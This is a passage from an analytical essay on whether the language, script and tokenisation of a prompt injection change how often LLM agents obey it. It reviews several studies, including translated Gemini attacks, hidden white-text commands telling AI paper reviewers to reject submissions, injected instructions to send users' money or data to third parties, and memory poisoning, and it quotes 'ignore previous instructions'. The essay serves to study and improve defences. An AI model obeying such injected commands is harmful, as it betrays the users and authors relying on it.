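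These searches ran in English. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues translated the TAP attacks on passport numbers into German, Spanish, French and Chinese and remeasured their success rates. Translation weakened 74% of the attacks, especially those that had worked best. Some that had done poorly in English improved, most of all in Chinese. Shi and colleagues present this as a baseline and say they did not study other languages systematically. The 74% figure is also based on a small number of texts, because there were so few attacks per search.

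### Regression to the mean

TAP selected attacks whose exact English wording happened to work on Gemini. That selection alone would make most of them weaker after translation.

Suppose an attack's success rate $s$ is the sum of two parts, $s = p + w$. The pretext, the story that makes the command seem legitimate, contributes $p$, which translation doesn't change. The exact wording contributes $w$, which averages zero across all wordings of the same pretext. A search that keeps attacks with a high $s$ will tend to keep wordings whose $w$ happens to be above zero. Translation replaces the wording and so loses this advantage. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of things picked for an extreme score to score closer to average the next time.

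Here is an invented example, in which the model is exactly as easy to fool in German as in English.

| Invented attack | Average over all wordings | English wording that the search found | Expected rate in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| D | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| E | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Mean | 52% | 70% | 52% |

Four of the five attacks get weaker in German, the one weak attack gets stronger, and the mean drops by 18 points. Paraphrasing the attacks in English would give the same last column. If the search had run in German, translating its attacks into English would have made English look safer.

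If the five English wordings were a random sample, translation would raise the success rates of about as many attacks as it lowered. Most fall because the search had already discarded most of the English wordings that happened to work poorly. Measurement error explains very little of this, since a success rate of 50% over 500 conversations is accurate to about 4 points either way.

Regression to the mean might explain why Chinese gained most if translation into Chinese preserves less of the original wording's effect. If a translation preserves a share $r$ of that effect, $w$, the expected change is $-(1-r)w$. German, Spanish and French share an alphabet and many word roots with English, so $r$ may be higher for them than for Chinese. Attacks with unlucky English wording should then gain most in Chinese, and the strongest attacks should lose most. If the strongest attacks held up as well in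 Chinese as in German, Chinese would have a real advantage. Shi and colleagues comment on which language gained most but not on which lost most.

### What rewording does in English

The missing control is a set of English paraphrases of the same attacks. Shi and colleagues ran something close to it when they tested a defence in which a second model paraphrases whatever Gemini retrieves before Gemini sees it. They tested it on attacks from three search methods: TAP; Actor-Critic, in which one model proposes attacks and another suggests improvements; and Beam Search, which adds random tokens to a command and keeps those that make Gemini more likely to comply. The figures below are for the best attack from each method, in a scenario where the attacker steals a passport number through a calendar invitation.

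| Search | No paraphrasing | Same search, paraphrased afterwards | Search run with the paraphrasing in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |

Paraphrasing lowered the best TAP result from 100% to 77.4%, a drop of 22.6 points, without any change of language. The attack that had scored 100% may well have lost more, because a different attack achieved the 77.4%, the highest rate among all the paraphrased attacks. Beam Search is an extreme case because its random tokens are meaningless and a paraphrase drops them.

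Paraphrasing can disrupt an attack in a way that translation does not, because the second model may refuse to repeat a malicious text, as Shi and colleagues note, and then Gemini never receives the command. The 22.6-point drop is therefore only a rough guide to the drop a faithful English rewording would cause, but it is large enough that a similar drop in German or French would be unremarkable.

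The last column shows that TAP got back to 95.2% when it developed its attacks with the paraphrasing in place. By analogy, a real attacker who works in Chinese from the start might do about as well as one who works in English, even if English attacks translate badly into Chinese. To find out, researchers would have to run the search separately in each language with the same number of attempts.

With that design, a failed search is hard to interpret. Actor-Critic and Beam Search did worse against the paraphrasing defence, and Shi and colleagues suspect that defences can give a search too poor a signal to learn from. A failed search in Swahili could likewise mean that Gemini resists Swahili commands, or only that the attacking model writes bad Swahili. Translating attacks in both directions would help. If Chinese attacks lose as much effectiveness when translated into English as English attacks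 lose when translated into Chinese, the loss probably comes from translation and not from either language.

Besides regression to the mean, there are at least two other possible explanations. The Language Boundary Effect that Moon and colleagues found would weaken a foreign-language command in an otherwise English conversation. Translation could also damage the parts of an attack that must match a function name exactly. All three explanations predict that most attacks get weaker, and the appendix cannot distinguish between them.

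### A model with nothing to get round

Under the safety-training explanation, translation should instead help the attacker. The Gemini test provides little evidence about this, because that version of Gemini 2.0 had no defences against injection in any language.

Google later trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks like these. Across 1,799 test prompts built from attacks on Gemini 2.0, the success rate was 92% against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. Trying translations of those attacks on Gemini 2.5 would be a much better test of whether the training carries over to other languages.

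A test of translated attacks on Gemini would still need English paraphrases for comparison, because the attacks now start from a low success rate and weak attacks tend to improve with almost any change. Shi and colleagues showed this with an English attack that worked in 4% of validation conversations. They randomly removed vowels and changed capital letters, keeping the best version at each step. After 100 steps, the attack worked in 32%. If misspelling an attack can make it eight times as effective, a higher success rate after translation into Chinese is weak evidence of a gap in Gemini's Chinese safety training.

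### One command in 484 papers

*Publish to Perish* (2025) reports that in June 2025, several papers on the preprint server arXiv were found to contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers.

Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, tested whether the language of such an instruction matters. They used 484 papers accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, each in its original form and in four altered versions. Each altered version had a command in white text at the bottom of the first page, in English, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic, telling the reviewer to reject the paper and give it a low score. The Japanese, Chinese and Arabic commands were machine translations of the English one.

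The reviewer was Llama 3, running on a laptop. It received the first 6,000 characters of each paper and returned a score out of ten and one of six verdicts, from strong reject to strong accept. The team set the temperature to zero, which removes randomness from the model's choice of words, so the same input should get the same review.

An author would want a better review, but the effect of a command to reject is easier to measure, because accepted papers start with high scores that can drop a lot. When *Publish to Perish* tried one of the real hidden prompts on GPT-4o, the model gave a very high rating with or without it. In the ICML experiment, three of the four commands lowered scores sharply. The percentages in this table are shares of all 484 papers.

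| Language of the command | Mean change in score | Harsher verdict | From accept to a lower category | From accept to strong reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% | 51.9% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% | 18.4% | 0% |

The 52.5% is probably a share of all the papers, since that is what the formula in Theocharopoulos and colleagues' paper divides by. Their text describes it as a share of the papers that Llama 3 had accepted at first, but then almost half of those would have survived the English command, which fits much less well with 99.2% of verdicts becoming harsher. Llama 3 apparently accepted a little over half of the papers at first, and the English command turned nearly all of those acceptances into strong rejections. The Japanese command did so for about four in five, and the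 Chinese command for about two in five.

The English, Japanese and Chinese commands all caused close to the maximum number of lost acceptances, so the difference between them shows more clearly in the scores and strong rejections. Llama 3 also obeyed the Chinese command, but less fully.

### Did Llama 3 understand the Arabic?

The abstract's description of the Arabic command as having "little to no effect" is true of the average score, but verdicts still changed on 37.0% of the papers. They became harsher, as the attacker wanted, on 19.8% of the papers, but not on the other 17.2%. About a third of the accepted papers lost their acceptance, though none of them dropped to strong reject.

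Because the temperature was set to zero, these changes most likely came from the added text. The model probably processed some of the Arabic, which affected its judgement without making it follow the command. The changes look like borderline papers shifting in both directions.

Poor comprehension is the simpler explanation for that pattern, which would be odd if Llama 3 had understood the command and declined to follow it. Declining would also be inconsistent with the model's behaviour in English, where it obeyed the injected command in nearly every paper and so had almost no boundary between instructions and data in this task. A strong boundary in Arabic alone would need some cause, and safety training is an unlikely one because it rarely happens outside English. Theocharopoulos and colleagues similarly suggest that Llama 3 follows instructions less reliably in Arabic because so much training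 is centred on English.

A model can understand a language well enough to follow an injected command even if it doesn't officially support that language. Chinese isn't on Llama 3's list of supported languages, but the Chinese command still made 88.0% of verdicts harsher. The Chinese and Japanese results also show that a command in a non-Latin script can work well in an English paper.

A more mundane possibility is that Llama 3 never received readable Arabic. The experiment extracted plain text from PDF files, which can easily garble Arabic because it runs from right to left and its letters change shape depending on their neighbours. Theocharopoulos and colleagues do not report checking that the command came out intact. They also worry that the command sometimes fell outside the first 6,000 characters, but this matters less because the English command was in the same place and almost always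 worked.

Three easy additions would settle most of this. Printing the extracted text would show whether the Arabic survived extraction. Giving Llama 3 the same Arabic sentence as a user instruction would show whether it can follow it. Placing a harmless Arabic sentence at the bottom of the page would show how many verdicts change when any Arabic text appears there. If the harmless sentence also changed about 37% of verdicts, the command's content would have had no detectable effect.

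Until then, the Arabic result is poor evidence of safety, because a newer model that handles Arabic well might follow the Arabic command as readily as Llama 3 followed the English one.

### One sentence per language

Nobody had tuned the English command against Llama 3, so regression to the mean is much less of a problem here than in the Gemini test. But the study used only one sentence per language. Its significance tests, with p-values below 0.001 for English, Japanese and Chinese, show that those sentences would lower the scores of other papers too. Showing that Chinese injections generally do less damage than Japanese ones would require testing more sentences in each language.

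The wording of an injected instruction can matter a great deal, as the misspelt attack on Gemini showed. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tried several wordings of a hidden instruction with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer. Repeating that test in each language would show how much the ranking of languages depends on the translations. A gap of one point between Japanese and Chinese could come from the translator's choice of verb. The gap between Arabic and the rest is too large for wording to explain, unless the Arabic translation was very bad.

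Results also depend on the model. The same attacks worked far less often on Gemini 2.5 than on Gemini 2.0, and Theocharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that other models might give different results from Llama 3. If a model already ignores the injected instruction in English, a translation can't work less well, but it might work better. The finding that English instructions worked better than Japanese, Chinese and Arabic ones comes from Llama 3 alone, which was already old in 2025, and the order could easily be different in a model with real defences.

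### What Anthropic reports by language

Developers could answer some of these questions from their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, gives prompt-injection results from outside testers and separate results for coding, computer use and web browsing. None of its headings covers injection by language. The section on multilingual performance lists two benchmarks, GMMLU and MILU, which test knowledge and understanding rather than resistance to attack. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection, and acknowledges in the same card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

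Anthropic announced the successor on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the new system card, with a heading for prompt injection but none for languages. He concentrates on what has changed, so the missing heading is weak evidence about whether the card covers languages.

A useful table of results could report just two rates for each language. The first is how often attacks developed in that language succeed, with the same number of attempts allowed in every language. The second is how often the model carries out the same commands when they come from the user. Without the second rate, a model that reads Arabic badly would look safe in Arabic.

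## Translating the user's request, the document or the whole task

Most non-English text an assistant reads comes from users and ordinary documents, not from attackers. Attacks succeeded more often when researchers translated the user's instructions, but about as often as before when only the document around an English attack was translated. When government testers translated whole tasks, including the tools, they found no consistent pattern because results varied so much between models and languages.

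### Foreign requests in an English environment

In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated four English test sets for agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and operate tools. The resulting benchmark has 805 tasks, each in English and eleven other languages. Of these, 400 come from the Agent Security Bench, which tests whether injected prompts, planted memories and similar attacks can make an agent misuse its tools. The rest cover mathematics, software repair and general assistant work.

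The team translated the instructions and left the environment (documentation, code and tools) in English. They did this partly because many people already use agents this way, for example by writing in their own language to a banking agent that runs in English underneath. Leaving the environment unchanged also kept the evidence and correct answers the same for every language, so they reason that a gap between languages should come from the language of the instructions. They acknowledge that the test therefore cannot show what happens to a Korean user whose agent reads Korean websites.

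The security tasks ran on the benchmark's own agent, which plays roles such as travel agent or system administrator. The agent used GPT-5-mini first and then Qwen2 7B, a small open model. The table shows the attack success rates. Its third column gives the results when software translated each non-English prompt back into English before GPT-5-mini read it.

| Language | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, translated back | Qwen2 7B |
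|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7% | – | 48.2% |
| Spanish | 39.2% | 35.7% | 57.6% |
| Italian | 39.2% | 35.5% | 59.2% |
| Russian | 39.5% | 37.2% | 61.5% |
| German | 40.0% | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Hebrew | 40.5% | 48.0% | 57.1% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 42.5% | 51.6% |
| Korean | 53.0% | 44.2% | 57.0% |
| Hindi | 55.0% | 48.0% | 63.3% |
| Japanese | 56.0% | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| Portuguese | 57.0% | 30.5% | 63.8% |
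| Chinese | 58.7% | 35.5% | 44.7% |
| Mean without English | 47.3% | 40.4% | 57.2% |

GPT-5-mini was safest in English, and its average failure rate in the other languages was 14.6 points higher. With 400 tasks, a rate near 40% is accurate to within about 5 points either way, so the model was clearly safer in English than in Chinese, but may not have been safer than in Spanish or Italian.

The order of the languages is strange, though. Portuguese and Spanish are close relatives with the same alphabet and plenty of training text, yet their results are almost 18 points apart. GPT-5-mini's results also fall into two groups, six languages at 39% to 43% and five at 53% to 59%. Arabic and Hebrew are in the safer group and Portuguese is in the other, so neither script nor the amount of training text explains the split. Some difference in how the team prepared or ran the tests in each language could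 produce it, although the paper gives no sign of one.

Weak comprehension does not explain the order either. Hofman and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini on GAIA, the general assistant tasks in MAPS. It solved 55.3% of them in English, 50.9% in Japanese (its best result in another language) and 43.3% in Spanish. But attacks worked far more often in Japanese than in Spanish.

Chinese is the least safe language for GPT-5-mini and the safest for Qwen2, so a fixed property of Chinese, such as its script, cannot explain both results. Hofman and colleagues attribute Qwen2's low rates in Chinese and Japanese to its strong alignment for tasks in those languages. That would fit Moon and colleagues' finding that a later Qwen model gave unusual weight to Chinese instructions in the higher-priority position. However, the Qwen2 figures are uncertain, because a second set in the same paper, apparently for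 the same model, puts English at 53.4% instead of 48.2%. Against that baseline, Arabic is slightly safer than English instead of slightly less safe. Repeated runs in the second set differ by less than 2 points, so chance variation is unlikely to explain the change.

### What translating back into English shows

Google DeepMind's test on Gemini lacked a control that reworded the same text in English. The translated-back column comes close to that control, because GPT-5-mini reads English in both the original and translated-back versions and only the wording differs. Its average rate on the translated-back text was still 40.4%, 7.7 points above its rate on the original English.

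The remaining gap probably arose because two rounds of translation changed the prompts in ways that happened to help the attacks. Hofman and colleagues see it as a sign of deeper limits in how agents reason across languages, but that seems wrong because the model was no longer reading another language. If translation did cause the gap, about half of the 14.6-point rise (6.9 points) depends on the language the model reads, and the rest could come from rewording.

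The split is rough because translating back into English adds its own errors, and it varies a great deal by language. Attack success in Portuguese fell from 57.0% to 30.5%, slightly below the original English, which suggests that Portuguese itself made the attacks more effective. Hebrew rose from 40.5% to 48.0%, so translating back into English did some damage there. Native speakers who checked a sample of the translated security tasks judged 97% of them good enough to answer, so gross mistranslation is unlikely to be the main problem, though translation can still make a prompt more or less forceful without changing its meaning.

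### Did the attack change language too?

Hofman and colleagues write that they preserved the benchmark's adversarial prompts exactly, as they did with equations and code, but later write that direct translations of English jailbreak prompts were enough to make agents break their policies. They also count the security tasks among those with a high share of translated text, which is more consistent with the prompts having been translated.

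If the attacks stayed in English, MAPS tested English attacks against requests in other languages. The result would agree with XIH-Bench, where English instructions were the hardest to override and Hindi ones the easiest. It would also be a concern for anyone who uses an English-language agent in Hindi or Korean, because an attacker wouldn't need to know the user's language.

The result is more surprising if the attacks changed language along with the requests, because Shi et al. and Theocharopoulos et al. both found that translating an attack mostly weakened it when the legitimate text stayed in English. Either translation would have to weaken the request more than the attack, or GPT-5-mini would have to recognise English attacks better than foreign ones, which the gap in safety training would explain. MAPS cannot separate these explanations.

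Running the same 400 tasks twice more, once with a Portuguese request and an English attack and once with the languages swapped, would help separate the effect of the request's language from that of the attack's. Each version would also need a trial without the attack, because the attack success rate alone doesn't show whether the agent could still do what the user wanted.

### English attacks in foreign documents

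The memory-poisoning study *Hidden in Memory* avoids that ambiguity because it kept the attack text in English throughout its multilingual test. The researchers used 200 documents, ten in each of 20 languages. Half of the languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Burmese, count as low-resource. The attack succeeds if the assistant stores a false entry about the user in its long-term memory.

The English baseline has separate injection rates for false entries about the user's preferences, beliefs or character and for entries meant to change how an agent acts later. These rates are for the stronger of the study's two attacks, against assistants with no added defence.

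| Model | English, preferences and beliefs | English, agent actions | 20 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95.5% |

The paper does not give the mix of false entries in the multilingual test. With the English set's mix of five entries about preferences and beliefs for every two about actions, Claude's English rate would be about 48%. Its multilingual rate of 66.0% is much closer to its English rate of 64.2% for preferences and beliefs alone. The simplest explanation is that the multilingual test used mostly entries of that kind, and that the language of the document hardly mattered. For five of the six models, the multilingual rate was within 2 points of the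 English rate for preferences and beliefs.

Kimi K2.6 is the exception, with a drop of 7.5 points. But its rate with the weaker attack was 10.7 points higher than with English documents, so foreign-language documents had no consistent effect on its safety. The types of document also differed, since almost all the foreign-language ones were BBC articles, while the English set included legal filings, patents and code.

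GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were so close to 100% in English that their results could hardly have got worse. Claude's and Gemini's results had more room to rise or fall, so they are better evidence that a foreign-language document neither hides an English attack nor exposes it. Two opposite effects could still have cancelled each other out, since an English command in a Burmese article stands out from the surrounding text but matches the language of the user's request.

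How the software presented the document mattered far more than the document's language. In a separate test on English documents, GPT-5.5 stored 97% of the false entries when the system prompt, document format and memory tool were modelled on OpenAI's product, and 3% when they were modelled on Anthropic's.

### What ten documents per language can show

The multilingual figures are totals over all 20 languages, and the paper doesn't report a rate for each. Ten documents per language would be too few to estimate those rates precisely. If an attack succeeded in all ten Amharic documents, the true rate for Amharic could be anywhere from about 69% to 100%. If it succeeded in five, the range would be about 19% to 81%. If an attack succeeded in all ten documents in one language, it would have to succeed in no more than five in another for the difference to be statistically significant.

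For one model, GPT-5.5, the totals rule out a large difference between languages. The attack failed only once in 200 attempts (a 99.5% success rate), so it worked at least nine times out of ten in every language. DeepSeek's 95.5% is less informative because the nine failed attempts could be spread across the languages or almost all be in Sinhala. Comparing the low-resource languages as a group with the rest would put 100 documents in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 20 points in Claude's results, but the paper does not report that comparison.

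### Whole tasks in eight languages

Government testers went further and translated the tools as well. In 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that test AI systems, ran a joint exercise on agents. It published results that July, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), and Seah, Zheng and colleagues followed with a full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The network has since changed its name. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviewed its joint tests and found none published after this one.

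The teams translated 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. They machine-translated the system prompts. The agents were two unnamed models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller one with open weights (Model B).

In 38 of the exercise's tasks, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent opened contained an instruction to send the user's money or private data to a third party. An agent passed if it ignored or refused that instruction. It failed if it followed the instruction even partly or refused the user's legitimate task, so a failure does not always mean that the attack worked.

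These are the pass rates on those 38 tasks for the languages whose teams reported enough detail. The Mandarin and Kiswahili figures combine the teams' separate rates for fraud and for information leaks.

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 8% |
| Japanese | 58% | 13% |
| Hindi | 61% | 11% |
| Mandarin | 39% | 16% |
| Kiswahili | 79% | 32% |

If the results are taken at face value, Kiswahili was the safest language for both models. English was the least safe for Model B but the second safest for Model A. With 38 tasks, each of Model A's rates could be off by about 15 percentage points. The 13 fraud tasks show how unstable the comparison is. Model A passed 4 of them in English, 1 in Mandarin and all 13 in Kiswahili.

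Some of that variation may come from the people marking the answers, since different institutes marked different languages. The choice of marker affected the Japanese team's results. Human markers gave Model A 66% in English and 58% in Japanese. When another language model marked the same answers, the rates were 26% and 29%, so English no longer led.

Canada's team, which handled Farsi, also found that injected instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English. The team suspects that the models were worse at following injected Farsi instructions, rather than more careful. Tools failed much more often in Farsi, and agents that began a harmful task often finished it in English but only got partway in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

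### Why the testers would not rank the languages

Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into the differences between languages. They ran each combination of language and model once, and a 2-point gap over the full set of 156 tasks is only about three tasks. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, and they report that uneven translation made the safety results less reliable.

Much of the trouble came from the tools. The teams followed each language's coding conventions, so the Farsi version kept tool names and documentation in English but translated much of the text that passed through the tools. The Hindi team replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with an Indian equivalent. Sometimes a name was changed in the task but not in the tool that looked it up, and the tool failed. In one Hindi task, an agent translated the names into English and found no match, while another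 left them in Hindi and succeeded. An agent that cannot open a file never reads the malicious instruction inside it, so tool failures can make a model look safer than it is.

Better translation would remove some of this noise but would not show which piece of text caused a difference. To find out, Zhou and colleagues' study of harmful requests translated the request, the harmful content, both or neither. Testing only the whole prompt would miss differences in how often Mistral Small 4 gave unsafe answers to the same 190 harmful requests.

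| Part in the other language | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Request only | 11.6% | 18.9% |
| Harmful content only | 22.6% | 19.5% |
| Both | 21.6% | 23.7% |

Translating both the request and the harmful content (the bottom row) adds 10.5 points in Spanish and 12.6 in Chinese, but the middle rows suggest that the two languages weaken the model in different ways. In Spanish, translating the harmful content accounts for the whole increase, and translating the request adds almost nothing. In Chinese, translating either part alone adds about 8 points, and translating both adds less than the two increases combined. The rates are accurate to about 6 points either way, so the contrast is clearer for Spanish than for Chinese. The words that connect the two parts stayed in English, so even the bottom row is not quite a full translation.

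An injection test has at least three pieces of text that can change language. If $\Delta$ is the change in attack success when all of them do, then:

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{request}} + \Delta_{\text{document}} + \Delta_{\text{command}} + \text{interactions}$$

Translating the whole task measures only $\Delta$. The terms on the right can have opposite signs, and there is reason to expect this, because a weaker language should make the user's request easier to override and the injected command easier to ignore. XIH-Bench, which covers 36 language pairs, found this kind of cancellation. English with English and Hindi with Hindi gave nearly equal results, while the two mixed pairs were far apart. So translating the whole task, even perfectly, could show no difference between English and Hindi even when the language of each part mattered a good deal.

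To measure every term, researchers would need to test all eight combinations of the three pieces in two languages. A test that translates everything uses two of the eight. It is the right test for finding out how safe a product is for people who work entirely in Hindi, but it gives developers little idea of what to fix.

| Study | Text in the other language | Direction of effect | What it can show |
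|---|---|---|---|
| Hofman and colleagues | The instructions, and possibly the attack | Attacks succeed more often on average | The risk of using an English-based agent in another language, but not which text causes it |
| *Hidden in Memory* | The document | Little change for most models | Whether English attacks survive in foreign documents, but not how languages compare |
| Seah and colleagues | Nearly everything, including tool content | Mixed, depending on model and language | Practical problems with fully translated agents, but not the cause of a difference |
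| Zhou and colleagues | Either or both parts of a harmful request | Depends on the part, language and model | Which part matters for refusal, but not for injection |

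## Tokenisation and script

Translating a command into Hindi also changes its script and how the tokeniser splits it, so the experiments described so far can't separate the effect of language from the effects of tokenisation and script. The evidence suggests that tokenisation explains little of what happens with injected commands, so a better tokeniser would probably not help much. Changing the script has large effects, but many of them seem to come from models failing to act on the text at all.

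### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it from a data-compression method. The algorithm starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the developer decides how many merges to make.

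In one example from Sennrich and colleagues, the training text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters "e" and "s" appear together nine times, and no pair is more frequent, so "es" becomes a single symbol. The next merges produce "est" and then "est" with an end-of-word marker. After ten merges, "newest" and "low" are single tokens, while "widest" still takes three. "Lower" takes four ("low", "e", "r" and the end marker) because its ending is too rare to have been merged.

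The same thing happens to whole languages. If most of the training text is English, most merges go to English pairs, and words in a rare language stay in small pieces. Many tokenisers also start from bytes instead of characters. An English letter takes one byte but a Hindi letter takes three, so the tokeniser needs merges just to assemble one Hindi letter. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found that the tokenisers of GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 average about one character per token in Devanagari, the script of Hindi.

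### Counting tokens for the same sentence

On a set of social media posts, GPT-4o's tokeniser has a fertility (tokens per word) of 1.36 for English and 1.61 for Hinglish, a mix of English and Hindi in Latin letters. That is 18% more tokens per word. The Hinglish posts also contain 8% more words than their English translations, so they need 28% more tokens in total.

Arimbur and colleagues compare languages by dividing the number of tokens that 2,009 professionally translated sentences take in each language by the number the same sentences take in English. With the tokeniser that OpenAI used from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average English sentence takes 26 tokens. The same content takes 41 tokens in Hindi, 131 in Odia and 358 in Santali, a smaller Indian language with its own script.

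Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same text can need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer tokenisers have narrowed some of these gaps. In OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o*, a short greeting went from 90 tokens to 31 in Hindi and from 145 to 33 in Gujarati. The gap for Santali, however, widened slightly. The table gives each language's token count as a multiple of English's.

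| Tokeniser | Hindi | Odia | Santali | Mizo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78 | 12.48 | 12.76 | 1.96 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.43 | 9.73 | 8.93 | 1.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.81 | 5.58 | 6.44 | 1.95 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.79 | 12.93 | 12.45 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 1.57 | 5.01 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Sarvam-30B and 105B | 1.31 | 1.43 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

DeepSeek's V4 models still tokenise plain text exactly as V3 does. The tokeniser from Sarvam, an Indian developer, shows that Odia script does not inherently require many tokens. Mizo uses the Latin alphabet but needs almost twice as many tokens as English on every tokeniser in the table, so a shared alphabet doesn't remove the difference.

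Fragmentation therefore depends on the tokeniser as much as on the language. If fragmentation weakens the boundary between instructions and data, the languages in which the boundary is weak should differ between models. Odia should be a problem for a model that uses Mistral-Nemo's tokeniser, but hardly a problem for one that uses Sarvam's.

### What fragmentation could change

Fragmentation affects the content of a message but not the role tag that shows where the message came from. A tokeniser stores each tag as one special token, separate from the merges, so the tag in front of a Hindi message is identical to the tag in front of an English one. In OpenAI's harmony format, the name of the role also stays in English.

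Tokenisation could still matter through the content, most obviously because a model may understand fragmented text less well. Single letters carry little meaning, and longer pieces rarely match the meaningful parts of a word. In every tokeniser that Arimbur and colleagues tested, at most 35% of the cuts inside Hindi or Marathi words fell at the boundaries between those parts. Poor comprehension would weaken an operator's rule in Hindi, but it would equally weaken an injected command in Hindi.

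Longer token sequences may also weaken the boundary between instructions and data. Sennrich and colleagues point out that longer text increases the distance over which a neural model has to pass information. They were writing about an older type of network, and current models can connect distant tokens directly, but distance may still have some effect. A web page that takes 1,000 tokens in English would take about 5,000 in Odia, which puts the end of the page much further from the system message and from the tag that marks the page as tool output. An injected command in Odia would also occupy more of the input than the same command in English, and both changes might help an attacker.

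*Hidden in Memory* offers some evidence against a large effect of length, since English attacks worked about as well inside foreign-language documents as inside English ones. But the English legal filings and patents may have been long to begin with.

Fragmentation could also make safety training less effective. Suppose a model has learned to treat English phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which consist mostly of whole-word tokens, as signs of an attack. The tokeniser splits the same phrase in Odia into fragments that were not in the training examples. A model that relies on memorised patterns might not recognise the attack, which would make it more likely to follow the injected command, provided it still understood the command.

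An injected command is less likely to succeed if the model understands it poorly, but more likely to if it is split into unfamiliar tokens. A study that reports only the attack success rate would measure the net effect, which could be close to zero even if both effects were large.

### Does more fragmentation make Hindi commands stronger?

In XIH-Bench, lower-priority instructions in Hindi were often the easiest to override. Six representative models kept 62.3% of their score when the conflicting instruction was in Hindi, compared with 56.8% when it was in English. If fragmented commands were harder to resist, as the simplest form of the tokenisation explanation holds, the Hindi instructions should have been hard to override.

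This result is evidence against the simple version, but it is what we would expect from poor comprehension. It is also weak evidence on whether unfamiliar pieces hide attacks, because most of the conflicts in XIH-Bench concern formats, tasks and personas and don't resemble attacks. In the access-code test, which does use attacks, English and Hindi had almost the same results, so either tokenisation made no difference or two opposite effects cancelled out. The regressions by Moon and colleagues control for language and model but not for the number of tokens, so they cannot settle the question.

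Qwen2.5's tokeniser uses 4.43 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and Mistral-Nemo's uses 1.79 times as many. The later models in XIH-Bench appear to have kept these tokenisers, so any effect of splitting Hindi into more tokens should be much larger in Qwen3-30B than in Mistral-Small. But both models' hierarchy compliance rates were about 1.5 times as high against Hindi instructions as against English ones. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two models and they also differ in training and overall compliance, but how easily Hindi instructions are overridden doesn't seem to depend much on how many tokens they are split into.

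A correlation between token fragmentation and attack success across languages does not show that tokenisation is the cause. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful requests on three models in English and five Indian languages. On average, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time in English, 6.1% in Hindi, 10.4% in Marathi, 21.1% in Kannada and 22.0% in Gujarati. Qwen2.5's tokeniser also fragments Kannada and Gujarati much more than Hindi and Marathi, but Kannada and Gujarati probably have less training text too. The match with fragmentation also depends on the tokeniser, since GPT-4o's uses slightly fewer tokens for Gujarati than for Marathi. The study did not control for tokenisation, and its results concern refusal, not injection.

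### The same language in another script

Changing the script while keeping the language fixed separates these causes better. Hindi suits this test because many people in India already type it in Latin letters. Romanising a text also changes how it is tokenised, but the effect on token count depends on the tokeniser. Romanised Hindi needs 0.43 times as many tokens as Devanagari with Qwen2.5's tokeniser, 1.23 times as many with Sarvam-30B's, and the same number with Mistral-Nemo's. If tokenisation matters, romanising should have opposite effects on models that use the Qwen and Sarvam tokenisers. If script matters, romanising should still have an effect with Mistral-Nemo's tokeniser, although the model may not be equally familiar with the two sets of tokens.

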